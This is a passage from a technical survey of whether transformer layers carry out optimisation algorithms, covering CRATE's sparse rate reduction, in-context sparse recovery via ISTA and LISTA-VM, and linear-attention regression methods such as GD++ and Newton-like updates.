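The last term counts the non-zero entries of Z. The coding rate R(Z) is ½ log det(I + aZᵀZ), where the constant a depends on the required precision. It estimates the information needed to store the tokens, and it is large when the token vectors are long and point in many directions. The term Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto several trained subspaces. When the whole objective is low, the tokens are compact within each subspace, spread out overall, and sparse.

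Each CRATE layer has two parts. The first, attention, is meant to take a gradient step that lowers Rᶜ. Each head uses a single matrix, the basis of a subspace, as its query, key and value matrix, where a standard transformer trains three separate matrices. The second part replaces the usual feed-forward network with one ISTA step, which uses a trained square matrix as the dictionary and a ReLU to keep the entries non-negative. This step has no explicit term for R. Yu and colleagues assume that the dictionary is close to orthogonal, in which case sparsifying the tokens should leave R about the same.

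The attention step involves cruder approximations. The exact gradient of Rᶜ contains a matrix inverse for every subspace, which is slow to compute. Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with the first terms of a series and then use a softmax to decide which tokens should influence each other. This gives an update of the form

(1 − s)Z + s × attention(Z)

for some step s. But the layer they build computes Z + attention(Z), without the factor 1 − s that shrinks the old tokens.

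A layer can raise the coding rate even for a single token with one entry z. With a = 1, the coding rate is ½ log(1 + z²), and an exact gradient step from z = 1 makes z smaller. The softmax over one token is always 1, so attention returns z. The derived update therefore leaves z at 1, while the layer as built doubles it to 2, which raises the coding rate from 0.35 to 0.80.

A longer paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), describes another departure. It replaces the subspace bases in attention's output matrix with a freely trained matrix and reports that this makes training much faster. Attention can then move tokens in directions unrelated to the gradient of Rᶜ.

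With about 23 million parameters, CRATE classified 70.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of about the same size.

### What CRATE's layers do to the objective

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA step, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet samples. In trained networks, both measures usually fell from one layer to the next. Sparsity did not improve at the last layer, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. Untrained networks did much worse on both measures. Yu and colleagues concluded that CRATE learns to compress and sparsify as designed. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still makes the same case in 2026, stating that each layer consistently lowers both measures.

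These measurements omit R, the term that rewards spreading the tokens out. Without it, a network could get a perfect score by setting every token to zero, since Rᶜ and the number of non-zero entries would then both be zero. CRATE can classify images, so it isn't doing this, but a fall in these two terms doesn't establish that the whole objective falls. Each layer also has its own trained subspaces, so Rᶜ is a different function at each layer.

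Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested the attention step on its own. They stacked 12 attention layers with random subspaces, fed in random tokens, and compared Rᶜ before and after each layer using the same subspaces. Rᶜ rose at every layer. When they replaced attention with exact gradient steps, Rᶜ fell, so the rise must come from attention's approximation of the gradient step.

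They traced the rise to a missing term. For small values of s, log(1 + s) is roughly s − s²/2. Lowering the first term makes s smaller, but lowering −s²/2 makes s larger. CRATE's attention update corresponds to the second term alone, so it raises the coding rate. In their test, Rᶜ still rose after they restored the first term, probably because the approximation is accurate only when s is small. At s = 4, the derivative of log(1 + s) is 0.2, but the derivative of the approximation is −3, which has the wrong sign.

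Hu and colleagues then measured the full objective in complete 12-layer networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective fell over roughly the first nine layers and then rose. So the layers as a whole could lower the objective even though the attention step, tested separately, raised the term it was meant to lower. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step does some of the compression. Training improved image classification, but as it went on, the objective from which Yu and colleagues had derived the layers rose at nearly every layer, in CRATE and in three variants of it.

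This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that training improved compression and sparsity. But the two groups used different data and measured different quantities, so both results could be right. If training compresses the tokens, R can fall along with Rᶜ, and a large enough fall in R raises the full objective.

The variants of CRATE differ only in how attention combines the outputs of its heads, so comparing their accuracy is another way to test whether following the derivation matters.

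| Attention step | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix made of the subspace bases | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| The same, with the sign reversed | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Output matrix trained freely (CRATE) | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Reversing the sign, which should make attention lower Rᶜ as the designers intended, improved accuracy. Transposing the output matrix improved it more, with no extra parameters and no derivation behind the change. On CIFAR-10, using the identity as the output matrix gave 83.18%, also better than the reversed sign, and a fixed random matrix came close at 80.73%. The differences in accuracy between these networks therefore don't track how faithfully they carry out the optimisation.

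The objective may still help predict how well a network generalises. Hu and colleagues trained CRATE models with different settings and compared 23 measures that might predict the gap between training and validation loss. In models with 384-entry tokens, the objective averaged over layers had the highest overall rank correlation with this gap (0.445, compared with 0.415 for the next best measure). But adding the last layer's objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on each dataset.

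A recent successor, *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), restores part of the derivation. It moves the expansion term R into the training loss, where a related penalty spreads out the network's final representations. It derives the layers from the other two terms using the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps two copies of the tokens, updates one for compression and the other for sparsity, and pushes the copies toward each other. The coefficients of the old tokens, the attention output and the correction between copies start at their derived values. Training can change them, but they must stay non-negative and add up to one. This rules out adding the full attention output to the full old tokens, as CRATE does.

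The new network has about a third fewer parameters than CRATE and almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.88% compared with 89.18%). Bai and colleagues support the design with accuracy, parameter counts and training loss. These don't measure whether individual layers lower the objective's compression term or increase sparsity.

Bai and colleagues also replaced every feed-forward network in a standard vision transformer with a bare ReLU and retrained it, using the predictions of a small pretrained vision transformer as extra labels. The smallest version shrank from 5.3 to 1.8 million parameters, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.19% to 91.37%. Nobody had derived that transformer's attention from an objective, so good accuracy without feed-forward networks is weak evidence for the derivation.

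### Reading a layerwise objective

A rise in the objective refutes the claim that a layer lowers it on those inputs, but not the claim that the layer takes a gradient step. A gradient step of size 0.4605, for example, can raise the objective ninefold. One can test whether a layer takes gradient steps by feeding it many different vectors and checking whether the change it makes is always the same multiple of the negative gradient. A layer that takes gradient steps with a trained step size passes this test however long the step is, but CRATE's attention fails it even where the objective falls.

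A rise can also come from measuring the wrong quantity. In the two-step example, either the cost or the distance to the solution rose at the second step while the other fell. A LISTA layer that passes on a rotated estimate would look bad on both measures.

A steady fall is easier to misread because many update rules produce one. Suppose a network computes the full solution x̂ in its first layer by some unrelated method and stores it in spare entries of its vectors. Each later layer then moves a visible estimate 5% of the way towards the stored answer. The distance to the solution falls at every layer, which satisfies the constraint that Hadou and colleagues imposed, and the cost also falls if it is convex. But the later layers compute no gradients and only move the estimate towards an answer the network has already found. Disturbing the stored answer would reveal this, but disturbing the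 visible estimate wouldn't, since the later layers would still pull it towards the stored answer.

Whether layers lower the cost also depends on how many are measured together. In the two-step example, a single step does not reliably lower the cost, but the two steps together shrink the error in every direction, and so reduce the cost to at most 22% of its starting value, whatever the starting point and whichever step comes first. An engineer who trained a schedule of known length knows where it begins and ends, and so which layers to group, but a researcher studying an ordinary transformer would first have to find that out.

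## Transformers that recover sparse vectors from a prompt

LISTA's weights are trained for one matrix A, whereas a transformer that solves sparse recovery in context has to work with whatever matrix the prompt contains. Each example in the prompt is a row aᵢ of A with its measurement bᵢ, and the model predicts the measurement for a new row. Both A and x* change from prompt to prompt, so the weights can only store what the prompts have in common, such as the number of non-zero entries in x* and the distribution of the rows of A.

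### Predictions about as good as the Lasso's

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on this task. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Each vector had 20 entries, three of them non-zero. The rows and the non-zero entries came from a standard normal distribution, and there was no noise. The transformer's squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives 1, was 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for the Lasso. Least squares, which ignores sparsity, did much worse.

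Garg and colleagues point out that the Lasso needs an iterative solver, while the transformer answers in a single forward pass. This doesn't show that the transformer's layers run such a solver. The problem is small enough to solve by brute force, because three non-zero entries among 20 allow only 1,140 supports. With four or more noiseless random measurements, only the true vector fits exactly, so trying every support would give perfect predictions. After five examples, both the transformer and the Lasso are far from perfect. Their similar errors show that they exploit sparsity about equally well, but they could do so in different ways.

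The match with the Lasso is also less close in other architectures. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained a 12-layer transformer on the same kind of problem with ten examples. They replaced the softmax in attention with a ReLU and let every position attend to the whole prompt. Their model matched the best standard method on four of five tasks. On the fifth, sparse regression, it beat least squares but matched the Lasso only for some values of λ.

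### A transformer built to run ISTA

Bai and colleagues used this architecture because they could prove what it can compute. They chose weights by hand so that each position stores the current estimate of x in spare entries of its vector. Each attention layer takes a gradient step on the squared error, and the feed-forward network after it applies soft-thresholding. The layers therefore run ISTA on the problem in the prompt.

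Their theorem gives the depth needed to bring the Lasso cost within ε of its minimum, with the squared error averaged over the m measurements:

number of layers = βB²/ε + 1, rounded up

Here β is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/m, and B is at least twice the length of the Lasso solution. This is ISTA's usual sublinear rate.

For prompts like those of Garg and colleagues with ten examples, β is roughly 5.8 and B² roughly 12, so the theorem requires about 7,000 layers to guarantee a result within 0.01 of the minimum. With 12 layers, it guarantees only a gap of at most about 6, which is uninformative because the zero vector already has an objective value of about 1.5. This worst-case bound therefore can't explain how a 12-layer model does well. A second theorem guarantees near-optimal predictions for noisy sparse problems, but the depth it requires grows as the noise shrinks,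 so it doesn't cover the noiseless experiments.

Bai and colleagues also prove that, given enough training prompts, the transformer with the lowest training loss predicts nearly as well as the one they built. The theorem assumes that training finds this lowest loss, and it concerns only prediction error, so the best transformer could be running a different algorithm.

Researchers are still proving that suitable weights exist for related problems. For example, *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) constructs a transformer whose layers approximate ISTA steps for a Lasso problem on features of each input.

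### Reweighting before gradient descent

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, started from trained models instead. Their vectors had 16 entries, at most four of them non-zero. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the error rose. The heads in the first layer all mattered to a similar degree, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the others. They scaled the results within each layer, so the results can be used to compare heads in the same layer but not to judge how much the layer matters.

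They then kept only the most important head in each later layer and trained the model further. Linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict the answer from a layer's vectors, did almost equally well on the pruned and original models at every layer. So one head per later layer is enough, but the original model may still have used the others, since the extra training could have made up for their loss.

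Chen, Zhao and Zou proposed that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on it. The first layer measures how strongly each column of A correlates with the measurements,

rⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢⱼbᵢ

and multiplies column j by rⱼ. When the columns are independent, rⱼ is on average proportional to x*ⱼ, so it tends to be small outside the support. Writing R for the diagonal matrix of these numbers and η for the step size, one can express gradient descent on the reweighted data as an update of the original vector:

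xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η/m)R²Aᵀ(Axₖ − b)

Each entry has its own step size, proportional to rⱼ². In the two-column example, the second entry should be zero. An ordinary gradient step from zero moves it 0.6 times as far as the first entry, while a reweighted step moves it only 0.216 times as far. This update exploits sparsity without thresholding, because entries outside the support move slowly and stay small if the algorithm stops early.

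Chen, Zhao and Zou prove that, with enough noisy examples, this method beats plain gradient descent and least squares on sparse vectors. Its guarantee matches the Lasso's up to logarithmic factors when there are at least as many examples as unknowns, but is worse when there are fewer, which is the usual case in sparse recovery.

To test the first half of their proposal, they gave a trained model labelled examples followed by several new rows, and took the first layer's output at the new rows. They ran gradient descent on these output vectors, using the true measurements of all but the last row, and predicted the last measurement. The error fell lower when the vectors came from models with four or eight heads than when they came from a model with one. This supports the idea that several heads help the first layer prepare the data. But the error would also fall quickly if the first layer had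 already written rough predictions into those vectors, so the test doesn't establish that the layer multiplies each column by rⱼ. They rely mainly on earlier studies of regression without sparsity to support the second half, that the later layers perform gradient descent.

### A LISTA step made of attention and a feed-forward network

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that transformers do something closer to LISTA. They argued that a transformer learns an algorithm suited to its training problems, which would explain why it needs so few layers. Like Bai and colleagues, they chose the weights by hand and used attention with a ReLU in place of the softmax.

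In their construction, each measurement takes up two positions in the prompt. The first holds the row aⱼ alone, and the second holds aⱼ with its measurement bⱼ. Every position also holds an estimate of x, which starts at zero, and a flag that distinguishes the two kinds of position.

Each attention layer has four heads. Two of them match the current estimate x against each row to get aⱼᵀx. Because of the ReLU, one head handles the positive values and the other the negative ones. Between them they add −(aⱼᵀx)Maⱼ to the estimate, where M is a square matrix stored in the layer's weights. The other two heads handle the measurements in the same way and add bⱼMaⱼ. The flag makes the first pair ignore the positions without a measurement, so each row counts only once. Together the heads add

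−Maⱼ(aⱼᵀx − bⱼ)

for each measurement, which is its row times its residual, multiplied by M. Summing over the m measurements gives −MAᵀ(Ax − b), and the layer divides this by the number of positions, 2m + 1.

The feed-forward network then applies soft-thresholding to the estimate. A transformer adds the output of this network to its input v, so the network has to cancel v as well as supply the new value. It can do both by computing

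−ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) + ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ)

The first two terms equal −v, and the last two are the ReLU form of S_θ(v) given earlier. Liu and colleagues print +θ instead of −θ in the last term, an easily corrected error that would subtract θ from every entry.

A full layer therefore computes

xₖ₊₁ = S_θₖ(xₖ − (1/(2m + 1))MₖAᵀ(Axₖ − b))

This update is called LISTA-VM, for LISTA with varying measurements. It has the same form as coupled LISTA, with MₖAᵀ/(2m + 1) in place of Wᵀ. Mₖ is learned during training, but Aᵀ comes from the prompt, so the matrix applied to the residual changes with the problem.

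In the two-column example, the prompt contains the row (1, 0.6) with measurement 1 and the row (0, 0.8) with measurement 0. Let M be 3.125 times the identity, so that dividing by 2m + 1 = 5 gives ISTA's step size of 0.625, and let θ be 0.0625. The first layer outputs (0.5625, 0.3125), as ISTA did. In the second layer the residuals are −0.25 and 0.25, so the first measurement contributes (0.25, 0.15) and the second (0, −0.2). Multiplying their sum by 0.625, adding it to the estimate and thresholding gives (0.65625, 0.21875), which is ISTA's second iterate.

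The model still has to turn its estimate into a prediction by taking the inner product with the new row. Both vectors are stored at the same position, and a linear read-out can't multiply one part of that position's vector by another. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a read-out that receives the new row separately and computes the product. With an ordinary linear read-out, they instead add an attention layer that compares the new row with estimates stored at earlier positions. Those estimates are less accurate because each position can use only the measurements before it. The bound on the prediction error therefore has an extra term that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In their experiments, the small transformer described below did better with the special read-out, but the difference became insignificant for long prompts.

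### The linear rate and its conditions

Liu and colleagues prove that suitable weights make LISTA-VM converge linearly to x*. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, bounded rows and vectors, and independent random rows whose entries have mean zero and are uncorrelated. If x* has at most s non-zero entries out of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error after K layers is at most ‖x*‖₁ρᴷ, where

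ρ = 1 − (2/3)γ + γ(2s − 1)√(log(n/δ)/(cm)) + γ√(log(s/δ)/(cm))

Here γ is a step size of at most 3/2, and c is a constant from a standard probability bound. The number of measurements must satisfy

m ≥ 8(4s − 2)² log(ns/δ)/c

The same weights work for any prompt at least this long, and with high probability for any A drawn from the same distribution. Theorems on earlier LISTA networks fix A in advance.

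Liu and colleagues attribute the linear rate to the matrices Mₖ, which they describe as approximating the inverse curvature. But their proof sets every Mₖ to the same multiple of the identity, so each layer takes an ordinary ISTA step with a threshold that falls from layer to layer. As with coupled LISTA, falling thresholds are enough for a linear rate if the columns of A overlap little. A more general M could help if some entries of the rows had larger variances than others, because it could give each entry of x its own step size. In the experiments all the variances are equal, and relabelling the entries of x or flipping their signs doesn't change the distribution of problems. This suggests that the best Mₖ is close to a multiple of the identity there too, in which case LISTA-VM would learn little more than one step size and one threshold per layer.

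The experiments used ten measurements of vectors with 20 entries, three of them non-zero, which is far fewer measurements than the theorem requires. With δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 5,670/c, and c can't exceed 1/4 for normally distributed measurements, so the minimum is more than 22,000. Even making ρ less than 1 takes more than 1,800. With 20 noiseless measurements, one could find x* by solving linear equations, without using sparsity. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, so the theorem does cover problems with fewer measurements than unknowns when n is large enough. For three non-zero entries, that means about 48,000 unknowns.

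A theorem that covers the experiment would need a different kind of proof, not just better constants, because the current proof relies on the columns of A having small overlaps. When A is 10 × 20, the rank argument used earlier for coupled LISTA shows that WᵀA has an off-diagonal entry of at least 0.229 in absolute value, whatever W is. The coherence condition then allows at most two non-zero entries.

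### Prediction errors on new matrices

Liu and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers. The smaller followed their construction, with four heads, ReLU attention and vectors of 42 entries. The other was a GPT-2 model with eight heads and vectors of 256 entries. They compared both with 12 iterations of ISTA and FISTA, and with 12-layer versions of LISTA, coupled LISTA, ALISTA and LISTA-VM.

When every test problem had a new matrix, GPT-2 had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer, LISTA-VM, FISTA and ISTA. The earlier LISTA networks, each trained on a single matrix, did worst. When tested on that matrix, they did about as well as the small transformer. The transformer therefore does about as well on new matrices as LISTA does on the matrix it was trained on.

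Liu and colleagues also trained LISTA and coupled LISTA on many different matrices, but their errors stayed around 3. Always predicting zero would also give an average squared error of 3, since x* has three non-zero entries with variance 1. Ordinary LISTA couldn't have done better, because its only input is b. With A unknown and symmetrically distributed, x* and −x* are equally likely given b, so the best estimate is zero. Coupled LISTA uses A to compute the residual, but multiplies the residual by a matrix W that can't suit every A. These failures confirm that the network needs to adapt this matrix to the prompt, but they don't show that transformers adapt it the way LISTA-VM does.

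Garg and colleagues used the same kind of problem, so one can put their results on the same scale by multiplying them by 3.

| Method, after ten examples | Squared prediction error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 3 | By calculation |
| LISTA and coupled LISTA, trained on many matrices | About 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| LISTA-VM | About 0.68 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-2-type transformer | 0.27 | Garg and colleagues |
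| Lasso | 0.24 | Garg and colleagues |

LISTA-VM's error is nearly three times that of the Lasso solved to convergence. ISTA and FISTA do worse than LISTA-VM in the experiment because they stop after 12 iterations.

GPT-2's better result counts against the claim that it runs LISTA-VM, but the small transformer's better result is harder to interpret. The small transformer can represent LISTA-VM exactly, so its training may have found better values for the step sizes and thresholds. Its training data was also much more varied. Liu and colleagues trained both transformers for a million rounds of 64 new problems, but trained LISTA-VM for 340 rounds of 100 matrices, or only 34,000 matrices. They also used different loss functions. The transformers were trained to predict measurements at every point in the prompt, while LISTA-VM was trained to recover x*. Training LISTA-VM on the transformers'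 data would help to show whether its update or its training limits its accuracy.

### When the non-zero entries are always in the first half

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues placed all three non-zero entries among the first ten positions in both training and test problems. Both transformers became much more accurate, while the other methods improved little. LISTA-VM caught up with the small transformer only when Liu and colleagues set the last ten columns of A to zero. This cut its error to about 0.07, almost a tenth of what it had been.

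The transformers had evidently learned where the non-zero entries could be. However, the restriction means that a model doesn't need to use sparsity to find the answer. Ten noiseless measurements of ten unknowns almost always determine the answer, so a model could ignore the last ten entries and solve the remaining equations by any method. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that the transformers use a sparse recovery algorithm such as LISTA-VM.

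LISTA-VM should also have been able to learn the restriction by itself. If the last ten rows of each Mₖ are zero, the last ten entries of the estimate stay at zero, which has the same effect as deleting the last ten columns of A. LISTA-VM therefore failed to improve much because of its training, not because of a limit of the update. So the error of a trained LISTA-VM is a poor guide to the best a transformer running this update could do.

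### From constructed weights to trained ones

Liu and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and compare prediction errors in experiments, but they do not examine trained weights. GPT-2 is also further from the construction than the small transformer, since it uses softmax attention and has no entries set aside for an estimate of x. For regression without sparsity, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise notes that it is unclear whether results from simplified settings carry over to standard transformers trained end to end. For sparse recovery from a prompt, the head-masking experiments of Chen, Zhao and Zou, which came before LISTA-VM, still seem to be the main attempt to intervene on trained models.

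The small transformer would be a good place to start because its input format has labelled entries for the estimate. A researcher could read those entries after each layer and check whether they approach x*. The trained model may store the estimate elsewhere or in rotated form, so not finding it there wouldn't rule out LISTA-VM. If the estimate is there, the researcher could overwrite it with an arbitrary vector and check whether the next layer updates that vector according to the LISTA-VM formula, with the same Mₖ and θₖ for every prompt.

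This intervention would also help distinguish LISTA-VM from the reweighting method. Suppose the researcher adds the same error to two entries of the estimate in turn, one whose column correlates strongly with the measurements and one whose column hardly does. If M is close to a multiple of the identity, LISTA-VM's gradient step corrects both errors at about the same rate. With reweighting, the step size is proportional to rⱼ², so the second error would barely shrink. The researcher could also replace the feed-forward networks with linear functions, because LISTA-VM needs the networks for soft-thresholding and the reweighting method doesn't.

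## Which algorithm linear-attention transformers run on regression tasks

If x* need not be sparse, recovering it from a prompt of rows and measurements is ordinary regression. The model no longer needs soft-thresholding, so researchers can leave out the feed-forward networks and the softmax and read an update rule from the remaining weights. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups studied models of this kind, and one studied a standard GPT-2 on the same task. They identified the algorithms as gradient descent, GD++, preconditioned gradient descent, a second-order method and EAGLE. Some of these names imply different behaviour, but others describe the same formula.

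### One attention layer as one gradient step

The transformer built to run LISTA-VM stores an estimate of x in spare entries of its vectors. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found simpler weights that store no estimate at all. Each position holds a row of A and its measurement. The last position holds the new row, q, and an entry p that starts at zero. A linear attention layer with their weights leaves the rows alone and changes the other entries:

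b ← b − γAAᵀb and p ← p − γqAᵀb

A gradient step of size γ from x = 0 gives x₁ = γAᵀb. The first formula therefore replaces the measurements with the residual b − Ax₁, and the second stores −qx₁, the prediction with its sign reversed. The next layer applies the same formula to the residual, which gives exactly the second gradient step, so K layers carry out K steps without storing x explicitly.

In the two-column example with γ = 0.625, the first layer changes the measurements from 1 and 0 to 0.15 and −0.3. For the new row (0, 1), whose true measurement is 0, the prediction is 0.375 after one layer and 0.281 after two.

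Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless prompts, each with ten examples of ten entries. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones, once they corrected for the fact that multiplying one matrix in the layer by a constant and dividing another by the same constant doesn't change the layer's output. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, and both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps once the update was multiplied by 0.75.

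This evidence is strong because it covers the weights and the behaviour on unusual inputs as well as the normal output. The evidence is weaker for standard attention, where a single softmax head could not match a gradient step, and two heads came closer by nearly cancelling each other's unwanted weights.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained why one layer ends up here. Suppose that the rows are normally distributed with covariance Σ and that x* is standard normal. They proved that the lowest training loss for one linear attention layer belongs to the step

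x₁ = (1/m)PAᵀb

where P is a fixed matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ. In a direction where the rows have variance λᵢ, P multiplies by

1 / ((1 + 1/m)λᵢ + (1/m)Σⱼλⱼ)

With many examples, P multiplies the gradient in direction i by about 1/λᵢ, so the layer takes longer steps in directions where the data vary little. With few examples, the second term limits those steps because the data are less reliable. For 20 examples and variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, P multiplies by 0.82 in the directions with the largest variance and by 4.3 in the direction with the smallest, whereas the exact inverse of Σ would multiply by 1 and 16. If all the variances are equal, P is a multiple of the identity and the layer takes a plain gradient step.

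P is part of the weights, so it can correct for unequal variances that all prompts share, but not for anything specific to one prompt's rows.

### GD++: changing the rows as well

Deeper linear-attention networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their layers also change the rows:

A ← A − cAAᵀA and q ← q − cqAᵀA

They called the combination of this change and the gradient step GD++. The change to the rows multiplies A and q on the right by the same matrix, G = I − cAᵀA. If Ax* = b and G has an inverse, then AG times G⁻¹x* is also b, and qG times G⁻¹x* is still qx*, so the correct prediction stays the same. G acts as a preconditioner computed from the prompt. It shrinks the large singular values of A more than the small ones, which lowers the condition number and makes the next gradient step more effective.

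The next table continues the example with the new row (0, 1). Gradient descent uses the step size 0.625 throughout. GD++ uses a gradient step size of 1/s² and sets c to 1/(3s²), where s is the largest singular value of the current A.

| Layers | Prediction by gradient descent | Prediction by GD++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.0024 |
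| 5 | 0.119 | 0.000004 |

The first predictions agree because the first layer computes its gradient step before the change to the rows can help. After that, gradient descent removes a quarter of the error at every layer, while GD++ removes a growing share.

The evidence for GD++ is strongest when the layers share weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies one layer twice, and GD++ with two tuned parameters matched its loss and predictions. Averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. In a five-layer network with separate weights, GD++ with ten tuned parameters matched the predictions almost perfectly, though less well on data far from the training range. Averaging the weights raised the loss except for some random initializations, so the claim that these networks run GD++ rests mainly on matching outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect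 that separate layers allow more kinds of rescaling than they corrected for.

They also checked whether the trained value of c was sensible. With 25 examples per prompt, training set c to 0.099. Over 10,000 problems, the eigenvalues of AᵀA ranged from 0.097 to 7.7. The layer changes an eigenvalue λ to λ(1 − cλ)², which cuts the ratio of the largest to the smallest over that range from about 80 to about 16. Slightly larger values of c are risky, because at c = 0.13 the layer would send the eigenvalue 7.7 to zero and lose the corresponding direction.

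Ahn and colleagues gave GD++ some theoretical support. They proved that, for networks of any depth, the training loss has critical points, or points where its gradient is arbitrarily close to zero, at which each layer changes the rows as in GD++ and takes a gradient step preconditioned by Σ⁻¹. This is GD++ if Σ is the identity. A critical point need not be a minimum, and they showed that the loss can have several critical points. Their three-layer networks reached this form from random starting weights, with a loss close to zero. But the researchers had fixed several blocks of the weight matrices at zero, so training could not have found an algorithm that needs those blocks.

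### The comparison with Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers do something much faster than gradient descent. They compared a trained model with iterative Newton, a method that approximates the inverse of S = AᵀA by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

and then estimates x as MAᵀb. Take an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, and suppose M multiplies it by v. M is exact in this direction when λv = 1, and each iteration squares the error 1 − λv. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. Methods with this behaviour have second-order convergence.

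Their model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with softmax attention, trained on up to 40 examples at a time, each a row of 20 entries. They froze the model and trained a separate linear read-out for each layer. They then found the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose prediction errors were most similar to each layer's. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

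In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues tested whether a fixed preconditioner could explain this speed. They gave the covariance of the rows ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, with new random eigenvectors in every prompt, so no single matrix stored in the weights can suit all the prompts. The model still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. The layers must therefore use information about the curvature of each prompt's problem.

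Fu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this singles out Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method that estimates curvature as it runs, also matched the layers at a steady rate. They prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and uses ReLU attention, so it doesn't describe the trained GPT-2. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that uses only linear attention and needs two layers for one Newton step of matrix inversion.

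GD++ is also a second-order method. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that, with suitable coefficients, it reaches error ε in a number of layers that grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. This is the same rate as Newton's method. The known limits on the speed of plain gradient descent don't apply because they assume that the data stay fixed, and GD++ changes the data matrix A at each layer. After K gradient steps, the estimate is a polynomial in AᵀA whose degree grows in proportion to K. Each GD++ layer replaces A with a cubic function of A, so the degree roughly triples with each layer.

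Fu and colleagues' results therefore count against gradient descent, whether plain or with a fixed preconditioner, but not against GD++. In a later version of their paper, they cite Vladymyrov and colleagues' result as further support for second-order convergence.

### Prompts with different amounts of noise

GD++ also depends on the training data. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear-attention networks on prompts with 20 noisy examples of ten entries each, with a noise level σ that varied between prompts. When σ is known, the best method is ridge regression, which shrinks the least-squares answer towards zero. Here it multiplies the answer by roughly m/(m + σ²), where m is the number of examples. This factor is 0.95 when σ is 1 and 0.44 when σ is 5, so a good network has to estimate the noise level from the examples.

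A network restricted to GD++ failed to do this. Its errors were close to those of ridge regression with one constant noise level for all prompts. Networks with diagonal weight matrices did much better, although they train only four numbers per layer. Two of these numbers give the GD++ update. Vladymyrov and colleagues worked out what each of the other two can do on its own:

- One multiplies the measurements and the stored prediction by a factor that depends on the sum of the squared measurements. Noisy prompts have larger measurements on average, so a negative coefficient shrinks their predictions more.
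- The other adds multiples of the measurements to the rows. In a simplified two-layer case, this makes the next gradient step shorter when the least-squares residuals are large.

Linear-attention transformers with five or more layers matched or beat a ridge regression that estimated the noise, had two extra tuned settings and inverted the matrix exactly. An iterative version without the extra tuning took about 100 gradient steps to converge.

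The failure of GD++ shows that at least one of the extra terms matters, but the two-layer calculation doesn't establish how a seven-layer network combines them. When trained with σ always 1 or 3, networks with full weight matrices had lower error than the diagonal networks at those noise levels and higher error at others. The two kinds of network seem to learn different algorithms, and neither is GD++.

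### EAGLE, an update extracted from trained weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, carried out the most detailed extraction from linear attention. They trained networks to fill in the missing block D of a matrix with four blocks:

| | Left columns | Right columns |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper rows** | A | C |
| **Lower rows** | B | D (hidden) |

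The target is the Nyström approximation, D = BA⁺C, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. If C holds the measurements and B holds the new rows, D is the least-squares prediction, so the task is regression with several measurements per row and several new rows at once.

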